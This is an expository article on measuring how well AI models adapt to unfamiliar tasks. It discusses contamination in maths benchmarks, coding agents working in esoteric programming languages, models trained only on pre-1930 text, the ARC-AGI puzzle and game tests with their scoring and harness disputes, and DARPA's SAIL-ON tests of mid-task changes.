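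Critics objected first to the statistics. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a critique from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, pointed out that scores on 100 problems vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, so a 12-point gap between its best and worst scores on 50 versions of the test is unremarkable. The critique tested each of the 25 models separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new problems, while one did significantly better. Taken together, the models gave weak evidence of a decline.

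The new problems were also somewhat harder. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template called for between 100 and 500. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three arithmetic steps right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference would account for most of the model's actual 5.9-point drop, though the estimate comes from a single template. For Llama3-8B, the same calculation gave a difference of less than one point.

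Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the models with a method that does not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only eight models showed a significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant after adjusting for the size of the numbers. When the models wrote Python code instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, large numbers no longer made a significant difference.

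Długosz and colleagues could explain the declines of two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, only by the repetition of learned patterns. Some of the other declines may also have been real, since 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of two or three points. All 20 models were small, and none was recent.

None of this explains the effect of the irrelevant remarks, which the conference critics found to be significant in every model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated that test with GPT-4o, one of the models in the original study, and with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks. These lowered accuracy about as much as in 2024, but many of them were not clearly irrelevant. In one remark, a review found that three of a basketball player's baskets were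 worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the player's total.

GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks to be truly irrelevant. Accuracy on those problems fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same was true of a larger selection made by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o was the same version as in 2024, so progress in AI can't explain its smaller drop. The ambiguity of the remarks is a better explanation, but probably not a complete one. A filter that uses a language model may mostly select remarks that language models easily recognise as irrelevant, and 117 problems are too few to rule out a small effect. The kiwi error is also harder to excuse, because small kiwis still count towards the total.

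A good score on altered problems rules out the simplest kind of contamination, in which a model remembers the answer to a particular question. The training data may still densely cover similar problems, because a developer can generate training examples from templates as easily as a tester can generate test questions. The new names and numbers are also only known unknowns, since a developer can foresee that they will vary.

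### New problems and unfamiliar languages

Testers can use problems written after a model was trained, instead of altering old ones. LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming problems, so testers can choose those published after a model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data end. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), five of six models score between 81.5% and 84.7% on the test's sixth version, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 41.2%. Each version becomes less useful over time, however, because models with later cut-offs may have trained on its problems.

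A recent problem also isn't necessarily new in substance. A contest problem published tomorrow may need only a familiar method, and may even have a semantic duplicate in the training data. Most of the CodeForces problems had such duplicates in Olmo 3's training data.

Human languages with almost no presence online are a more demanding test. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) tests models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. A model reads a grammar of the language and then translates sentences. The grammar explains, for example, that the ending *-et* turns *leng*, "village", into *lenget*, "villager", and it also contains many Kalamang sentences with English translations. The researchers separated the explanations from the translated sentences and found that nearly all the benefit came from the sentences. The models had used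 new material, but mostly by drawing on examples rather than learning rules from the explanations.

Rare programming languages allow a closer comparison, because testers can set the same problems in a familiar language. Sharma and Chopra chose 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and five deliberately strange languages. A Brainfuck program uses only eight symbols to move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. Sharma and Chopra counted about 685,000 projects tagged as Python on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

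The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the rare languages, no model scored above 11.2% with any of five prompting methods, though the prompts included documentation for the language. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

The Python results control for the difficulty of the problems but not of the languages, and people find Brainfuck hard too. A rare language designed for practical use would be a better control. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how models can learn such a language during use, with Huawei's Cangjie as an example.

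### What changed when models had tools

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra later repeated the test in four of the languages with models acting as coding agents. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times and keep notes from one problem to the next. They could submit each solution for marking up to three times. GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took part in both studies. The table gives the share of problems each model solved. For the earlier study, it uses the model's best result from the five prompting methods, three of which allowed up to five rounds of correction.

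| Language | GPT-5.4, prompting | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompting | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4's low scores in the first study therefore did not mean that it couldn't adapt to these languages. But tools alone were not enough. The EsoLang-Bench website had earlier reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck. Kimi K2.5 also improved little except in Whitespace, although its LiveCodeBench score was almost the same as GPT-5.4's (83.9% against 84.1%). Two models can score about the same on familiar programming tasks and still differ greatly in how well they handle an unfamiliar language.

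Instead of writing Brainfuck directly, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated it, a strategy that Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of working code. The generator could use named variables to keep track of what each memory cell contained, which is very difficult in Brainfuck.

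When Sharma and colleagues banned this strategy, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as Python ones for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse with Rust. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* reports similar behaviour in more ordinary languages, with agents sometimes writing a prototype in Python first when the language was unfamiliar.

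Knowing the strategy did not enable Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry it out. It solved 12 Brainfuck problems both before and after Sharma and colleagues described the strategy to it in writing. With a small Python library for building generators, it solved 64. The library contained no solutions to the test problems, but it did supply much of what Claude Opus 4.6 had built for itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only seven problems even with the library.

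These results at least partly rule out several rival explanations for the strongest agents' performance. Very little training text exists in the rarest of these languages, and companies have little commercial reason to produce more, so contamination and dense coverage of the languages are unlikely. The prompt did not suggest metaprogramming, so the testers did not supply that strategy. Blind trial and error is also a poor explanation, because when Sharma and colleagues let agents run their programs more often, Claude Opus 4.6 improved but Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero.

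The agents still relied heavily on preparation. The problems themselves were familiar, and programmers have long written code generators, including some for Brainfuck, so the idea of writing one may have come from the training data. But the agents had to apply it to unfamiliar rules and correct their own mistakes. This is good evidence of adaptation to a new language, though not to a new kind of problem. Success in a language invented for the test would be stronger evidence, because its rules could not have been in any training data.

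### Models trained on dated text

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and test it on later ideas. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing whether a model could generate the right questions about a discovery that should be absent from its training data. He noted that this is difficult because most models train on nearly everything people have written. Epoch AI has tried a similar test, using a recent method for training models as the discovery, but training only on older text lets testers use discoveries that are now well understood.

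Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

It would be much easier to tell a modern model to forget, but *Time Machine Experiments* notes that prompts like this don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially if it is only indirectly related to the question. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives examples that tell the model its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year. A model told to stop at the end of 2019 and then forecast air travel for 2020 might not mention the pandemic, yet still predict a collapse in travel.

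Training from scratch avoids this problem, but modern information can still leak in. Old texts exist mainly on paper, so developers need software to turn scans into text. Modern AI systems that do this sometimes insert present-day facts, so Talkie's developers used conventional text recognition. Modern information could also come from a recent introduction to an old book, or from any modern text that developers use to teach the model to answer questions.

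*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to look for leaks. The researchers collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable a description of each event, together with its year, was under their own model and similar ones. They also asked the models about the events. Descriptions should become more improbable for events after a model's cut-off, and the measurements roughly followed that pattern, starting to rise around the cut-off and reaching a higher level afterwards. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak, unless the model guessed. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may have come from a modern account of it. The method is better at finding general leakage than at finding a single physics textbook, which could be enough to spoil a test about physics.

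A model may write fluently about an idea too recent to have appeared in its training data. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a language model that writes Classical Chinese. When asked about the internet, it wrote about manufacturing quotas in the style of a Qing dynasty official. It explained Bitcoin through the ritual use of jade in the Zhou dynasty. These answers are evidence that the modern meanings had not leaked into its training data. They are also poor adaptation, because the sensible response to an unknown word is to say that one doesn't know it.

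Testers can give such a model more than an unfamiliar word. According to the website AI Productivity, a developer named Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. Hla filtered out references to relativity and quantum mechanics, then trained the model further on about 2,600 early physics texts and about 53,000 question-and-answer pairs. In the test, the model received experimental observations that had led to quantum theory.

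This is a fair test of whether a model can explain evidence, but a physicist in 1899 did not know which of many puzzling observations would matter. By choosing the relevant observations, the tester supplies part of the solution. The wording of the prompt can supply more. If it asks whether light might come in separate packets, the model only has to agree. Such a test can meet the system-centric standard even though the tester's knowledge of the answer affects the result.

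Demis Hassabis has proposed a famous version of the test, which is to train a model on text up to about 1911 and see whether it can reach general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The date makes a large difference because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity, proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had also been studying curved spaces for decades. The model would still have to connect gravity with the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, but a model with a 1904 cut-off would, in Chollet's terms, be missing much more of the solution.

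Success would be easy to recognise because general relativity makes exact predictions. For example, it accounts for a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit that astronomers could not explain with Newton's laws. If the training text were clean and the prompt gave no hints, contamination and dense coverage would be very poor explanations for how the model produced the right equations.

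Failure would be harder to interpret. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, a small fraction of the many trillions used for frontier models, so a dated model may fail because it is weak at physics in general. Testers could check this by also testing it on easier discoveries made just after its cut-off, including some that physicists of the time found routine. If it failed at those too, its failure to find general relativity would be little evidence about whether a stronger model could.

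## The ARC-AGI tests: unfamiliar puzzles and games

A past discovery can test adaptation only in a model whose training data predate it, so testers who want many new tasks for current models have to invent them. Chollet did this in 2019 with a set of grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation followed with harder puzzles in 2025 and video games in 2026. AI systems did badly on each test at first. They took about five years to make real progress on the first, little more than a year to master the second, and about five months to master the third.

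### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, coloured shapes might drop to the bottom, or everything except the largest shape might disappear. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to one more grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering answers to other puzzles doesn't help, and the few examples are not enough for ordinary statistical learning. Working out the rules requires only basic knowledge of objects and simple geometry.

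Because of this design, language models did poorly on the puzzles for years. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on its newest test, models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026. Two methods improved results in 2024. Test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using each puzzle's examples, reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in that year's competition. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made progress by reasoning at length before they answered.

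ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules more complex. A puzzle may require applying several rules in sequence, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer from the examples. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the older puzzles. At the launch in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without reasoning scored 0% and that public reasoning systems scored in single digits. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

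By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Small systems soon reached similar scores. Competition entries have to run without internet access, so they can't call on a frontier model, but in December 2026 four teams passed the 85% mark, which nobody had reached in earlier years. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative, scored 91.25%, according to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

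### How the puzzles became familiar

The foundation blames the high scores on dense coverage, which was possible because the private puzzles resembled the public ones. It kept the private puzzles secret and doesn't blame leaked answers.

Some competitors openly trained on synthetic puzzles. The NVIDIA team that won in 2025 combined them with test-time training, on a model of only 4 billion parameters. The evidence that frontier models were trained on such puzzles is indirect. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code unprompted, but it could have learned the code from ordinary web pages about the test.

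Very small models better show how far coverage alone can go. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data and altered copies of it. The model can do nothing except ARC puzzles, but it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Mithil Vakde, who built a similar solver, gives a likely reason in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*: every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

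A good score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of broad generalisation. Cognizant's model has to work out which rule each puzzle uses, much as the transformers of Raventós and colleagues had to work out each new regression, but it stays within the family of tasks it trained on. This explanation applies less to ARC-AGI-2, where the model solved only about 17% of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports an almost as good score, 13.33% on its public evaluation puzzles, for a program that searches for short rules and uses no neural network.

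The foundation also concluded more broadly that reasoning models do well wherever their training covers a domain thoroughly and answers can be checked exactly, and grid puzzles meet both conditions. It says that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of the domain. That overstates the difference, since people also reason worse outside the fields they know, as Goedecke pointed out. But the foundation's practical lesson for test designers, that private tasks have to differ in kind from anything public, doesn't depend on this contrast. The foundation built its next test accordingly.

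### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and on each turn can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves or what the keys do.

In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint or pours it out. The player has to discover both effects, notice a pattern in the top left corner, and guess that the aim is to reproduce it. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle only requires inferring a rule from examples somebody else chose, whereas here the player also has to decide what to try, work out what counts as success, and plan a series of moves.

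The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to avoid similarities to existing games, and compared the lengths of solution programs to check that their own games differed from one another. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

To limit blind search, the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they allowed it to win first levels more often. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

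Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning the foundation uses them to test companies' models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The foundation uses the last 55, which are fully private, for the offline competition. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers plenty to train on. In ARC-AGI-3, the private games are harder than the public ones, and their mechanics (the rules for what objects and actions do) deliberately overlap little with those of the public games. A developer who studied all 25 public games would know the screen and controls but still meet unfamiliar mechanics.

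### Human players

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received the same information as the models and had one attempt at each game. A game qualified only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. The foundation describes the resulting test as one that humans can solve completely.

That is true of people taken together, but a typical player would not solve every game. In the public-game results listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, about 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The private games are harder still. A model that solves every game therefore does considerably better than the average person tested, even if its efficiency is ignored.

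### Scoring by actions

In ARC-AGI-3 a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Because the ratio of human to model actions is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. A model scores zero on any level it doesn't complete.

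The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model completes the first four at 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 times human efficiency. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.75 / 15, or about 32%

The model finished four of the five levels and never took more than twice as many actions as the baseline, but it earned less than a third of the credit. A model can therefore succeed at a fair amount of ARC-AGI-3 and still get a low score.

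A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, and the surplus can make up for slower play on another level. (The paper's formula squares the capped ratio, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the limit as 115%.) The surplus can't make up for unfinished levels, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 in the example. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

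The foundation changed the human baseline three weeks after the launch. The baseline had been the action count of the second-best player on each level, and no level could earn more than 100%. The foundation found that one lucky early choice could give a player an action count that nobody else could match, and that one slow level could lower the score for an otherwise excellent game too much. It therefore moved the baseline to the median of the players who completed the level and raised the cap. It estimated that these changes affected scores by about half a percentage point. Later statements that a model was more efficient than people refer to this baseline, which is easier but still excludes everyone who failed the level.

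Only actions in the game count towards the score, so a model may reason without limit between moves. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing time. The score penalises a system that tries everything in the game, but not one that first works out the rules and then searches through thousands of plans between moves.

### Why the first models failed

All the frontier models scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% for the leader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, under the original baseline. In the foundation's paper, which uses the new baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. A model that matched the human baseline on the first level of a five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7%, so the models were usually failing to match it even on the first level.

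Simpler programs had done better in a preview contest the previous summer, though on different games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small network that learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The foundation describes it and the runner-up as informed search, which explores as much as possible to try to find a winning combination.

The foundation then studied 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. It used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

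The most frequent failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern in the corner.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout. The models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, and used their moves to test rules that didn't apply. This looks like task recognition, in which a system picks the most similar familiar task even if none is right.

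Finally, a model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character, which the layout happened to make harmless. This early success reinforced the mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

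The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, sometimes including the right one, but seldom settled on any. In the game ar25, it correctly described a mirror effect, then suggested the game might be Tetris or Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is a little less direct, because the foundation had to use a special mode to get explanations from the model, and the official score came from a different run.

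These replays are better evidence than the scores are that the models lacked a way of adapting to the games. The models could see the screen and often described single effects correctly, but they were poor at combining those observations into a theory and at giving up the theory when it stopped working.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose very quickly in the second half of 2026. In the foundation's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other column gives results from a setup that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

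| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

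The Standard scores of the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's analysis of 4 December. OpenAI itself ran the test that gave the 38.3% score, and the foundation ran the later tests.

GPT-6 Astra was the turning point. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it kept its reasoning, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the mechanics. Before the launch, it had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

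This is strong evidence against exhaustive search. A program that ruled out one action after another would need far more moves than a person who had understood the game, and most levels are almost impossible to win by luck.

In its notes, the model also recorded the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its unfinished plans, using a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. In one game it wrote that a mechanism should extend to length 3, then another should retract to 2, then the first should shorten to 1. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had no such check when it carried a wrong theory from one level to the next. The code-running test gave the model tools that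 the human players did not have, so it isn't a fair comparison with them.

Efficiency is less useful for telling fast learning from prior knowledge. A fast learner needs only a few moves to work out an unfamiliar mechanic, and a player who already knows the mechanic can skip those moves, so both use few actions. In Chollet's terms, the action count measures experience during the test but not priors.

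It also does not measure cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness

The gap between the two harnesses had caused a dispute before GPT-6 Astra appeared. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. With the reasoning retained, the model scored 38.3%, which would have put it ahead of Claude Opus 5. The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, describes a further disagreement about whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

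Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, provided that testers reported them and their cost. The foundation has since published results for both harnesses, and calls the one with provider features the Provider Adapter.

Critics still thought the 99.9% was misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different harnesses. It also noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

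The comparison in the headlines was unfair, but a fair one doesn't support the title of TNW's article. When both models keep their reasoning, switching to the new model raises the score from 38.3% to 99.9%, or about 62 points. In the Standard harness, the switch raises it from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points.

Retained reasoning contains nothing about the games except what the model itself has worked out while playing, so it doesn't supply a strategy either. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model without this ability has a disadvantage that no human player had. In the Standard harness, the model also has to decide what to write down for a future self that will remember nothing else. This may explain why GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in that harness with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. A model that does no hidden reasoning probably does more of its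 thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

It is harder to say how much the Duke University harness supplied. The harness lets a model run Python code to search the record of everything it has seen and done. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game (a variant of tr87) but stayed at 0% on another (bp35). The foundation presents the two results as proof that a harness made for known games doesn't help with unknown ones. However, according to its paper, the researchers worked with three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time. tr87 is also easier than bp35, since six of 12 people solved it, compared with two of 14 for bp35. The contrast may therefore show that a searchable memory was enough for the easier game but not for the harder one.

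Other results support this reading. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores on the public games, lists the Duke team's agent at 50.2% in March 2026. By the end of July, before GPT-6 Astra came out, three other agents had listed scores of 99% or more. One of them, Retrodict, is not allowed to act on a theory until the theory has reproduced the recorded history of the game. Another writes the game's rules as a working program and uses it to plan. Both methods directly address the failures in the replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and neither is specific to one game.

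But developers could study the public games while they built these agents, and a harness can contain knowledge of those games as well as a general method. To show this, the foundation built a harness with as much human knowledge of the public games as it could include, and it scored 95.3%. High scores on the public games are therefore evidence of adaptation only if we also know what the developers put into the harness.

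### Whether the games were still new

The semi-private games are a better test, but the foundation's worry about the grid puzzles applies to them too. A laboratory could write thousands of small grid games with hidden rules and train a model on them. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants to leave systems prepared this way off its official leaderboard. It can enforce that for a harness by reading the code, but not for a closed model, because it can't inspect the training data.

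Laboratories could have trained on look-alike games, because by September 2026 the games' controls and look had been public since the preview more than a year earlier, and anyone could play 25 finished games. They also had a motive, because the test had become a prominent measure of progress. This does not show that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained on such games, and the foundation's account of GPT-6 Astra does not discuss the question.

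Models from all three companies passed 96% within ten weeks of one another. This could be because they all trained on similar games, or because they all improved at long tasks in general.

Preparation for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at least, doesn't carry over to the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles in November but 2.55% on the games, so the puzzle scores don't measure a general ability to handle new tasks.

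Size or general competence seems to matter as well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% on the games in late September, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% nine days later. If Anthropic did train both on look-alike games, that training was not enough to make the smaller model good at the test games. But the company may have trained them differently, and the results page doesn't list the harness used for each score.

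If a laboratory did train a model on a large range of look-alike games, the result might resemble DeepMind's AdA, which was trained on an enormous number of generated tasks and learned to experiment in new ones. The model would still have to discover the mechanics of each private game, because the private games overlap little with the public ones. But its developers would have foreseen that family of games, so the hidden rules would be known unknowns. Success would therefore meet the system-centric standard but not the developer-aware one.

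The earliest results are the cleanest evidence under the developer-aware standard. In March 2026, developers had seen only a few preview games and had had little time to prepare. Their models failed almost completely at games that untrained people could often finish in under ten minutes. The September scores show that newer models can learn unseen mechanics efficiently, but not how those models would have done if the format itself had been new to their developers.

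There is also a small risk that the semi-private games have leaked, since every official test sends them to the company whose model is being tested. The fully private games don't carry this risk, because the systems that play them run offline.

### The offline competition

Entrants to the offline competition openly prepare for the format, so their scores measure how well a prepared system copes with unseen games but are no evidence about unforeseen formats. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December 2026 with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and Chen came second, 1.40 points behind. Nobody claimed the track's $700,000 grand prize.

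An earlier entry by Tufa Labs, called The Duck, won the first interim prize in June. It used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run locally, and let the model write and run Python as it played. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team's handmade tools hurt the model's performance, and that it did better when it improvised. If a supplied strategy had been responsible for the score, one would expect the tools to have helped. The team attributed its gains mainly to better base models and to showing the model pictures of the board.

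The third-placed entrant in June found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the private ones. One would expect this if the foundation succeeded in making the private games different, and it is another reason to discount public scores.

### What the games leave out

The foundation calls GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't regard it as proof of artificial general intelligence. Before any model succeeded, it had said that even a perfect score wouldn't be proof. The games have a narrow format, and each has a definite goal. Their rules are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a player who has worked out a rule can rely on it. Every game also has a solution that at least two people found within half an hour. A player who is stuck therefore knows that something on the screen will work, whereas someone whose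 car won't start doesn't know whether anything they can try will fix it.

ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require people or systems to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. Its first scores will be the most informative about how well systems adapt to something their developers had not foreseen, particularly if the foundation keeps the format secret until the launch. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation released a preview eight months before the full test.

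## Changes introduced in the middle of a task

A player who starts an ARC-AGI-3 game knows that it will be unfamiliar. But new situations often arise without warning in the middle of a familiar task. To test how systems handle this, researchers let a system play a game it already plays well, then change the rules, objects or opponents unannounced. The system has to notice that some of what it knows is no longer true and work out which part to replace.

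### Who knows about the change

The largest programme of such tests was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* that earlier researchers had often designed both the system and its test, so they knew what changes to expect. In SAIL-ON, ten teams built agents, and six separate evaluation teams invented the changes and kept them secret. The settings included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. By the end, each agent had to work in three settings and a military one.

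The programme sorted changes into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that don't act for themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other players | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other players behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
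| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
| Environment | General conditions | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What players have to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Developments that no player directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Agents train only on the ordinary game. Each trial starts with more ordinary games, then the testers introduce a change at a point the agent doesn't know in advance, and the change lasts until the end of the trial. They run many trials, with the change at different points. They also test a baseline agent that is good at the ordinary game but has no method for adapting.

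### Separate scores for noticing and coping

A detection is correct if the agent raises the alarm after the change and never before it. The testers record the share of trials with a correct detection, the share with a false alarm, and the average delay in the correctly detected trials. Pinto, Renz and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* that ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because an agent that declared every game abnormal from the start would be right most of the time if the change came early.

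In an invented example, an agent raises the alarm after the change in 14 of 20 trials, before it in four, and never in two. Its detection rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. The average delay covers only the 14 correct trials, so an agent that noticed only obvious changes could still have a short average delay.

The testers measure performance separately. Here are invented win rates for three agents:

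| | Baseline | Adaptive agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| First tenth of the games after it | 30% | 30% | 60% |
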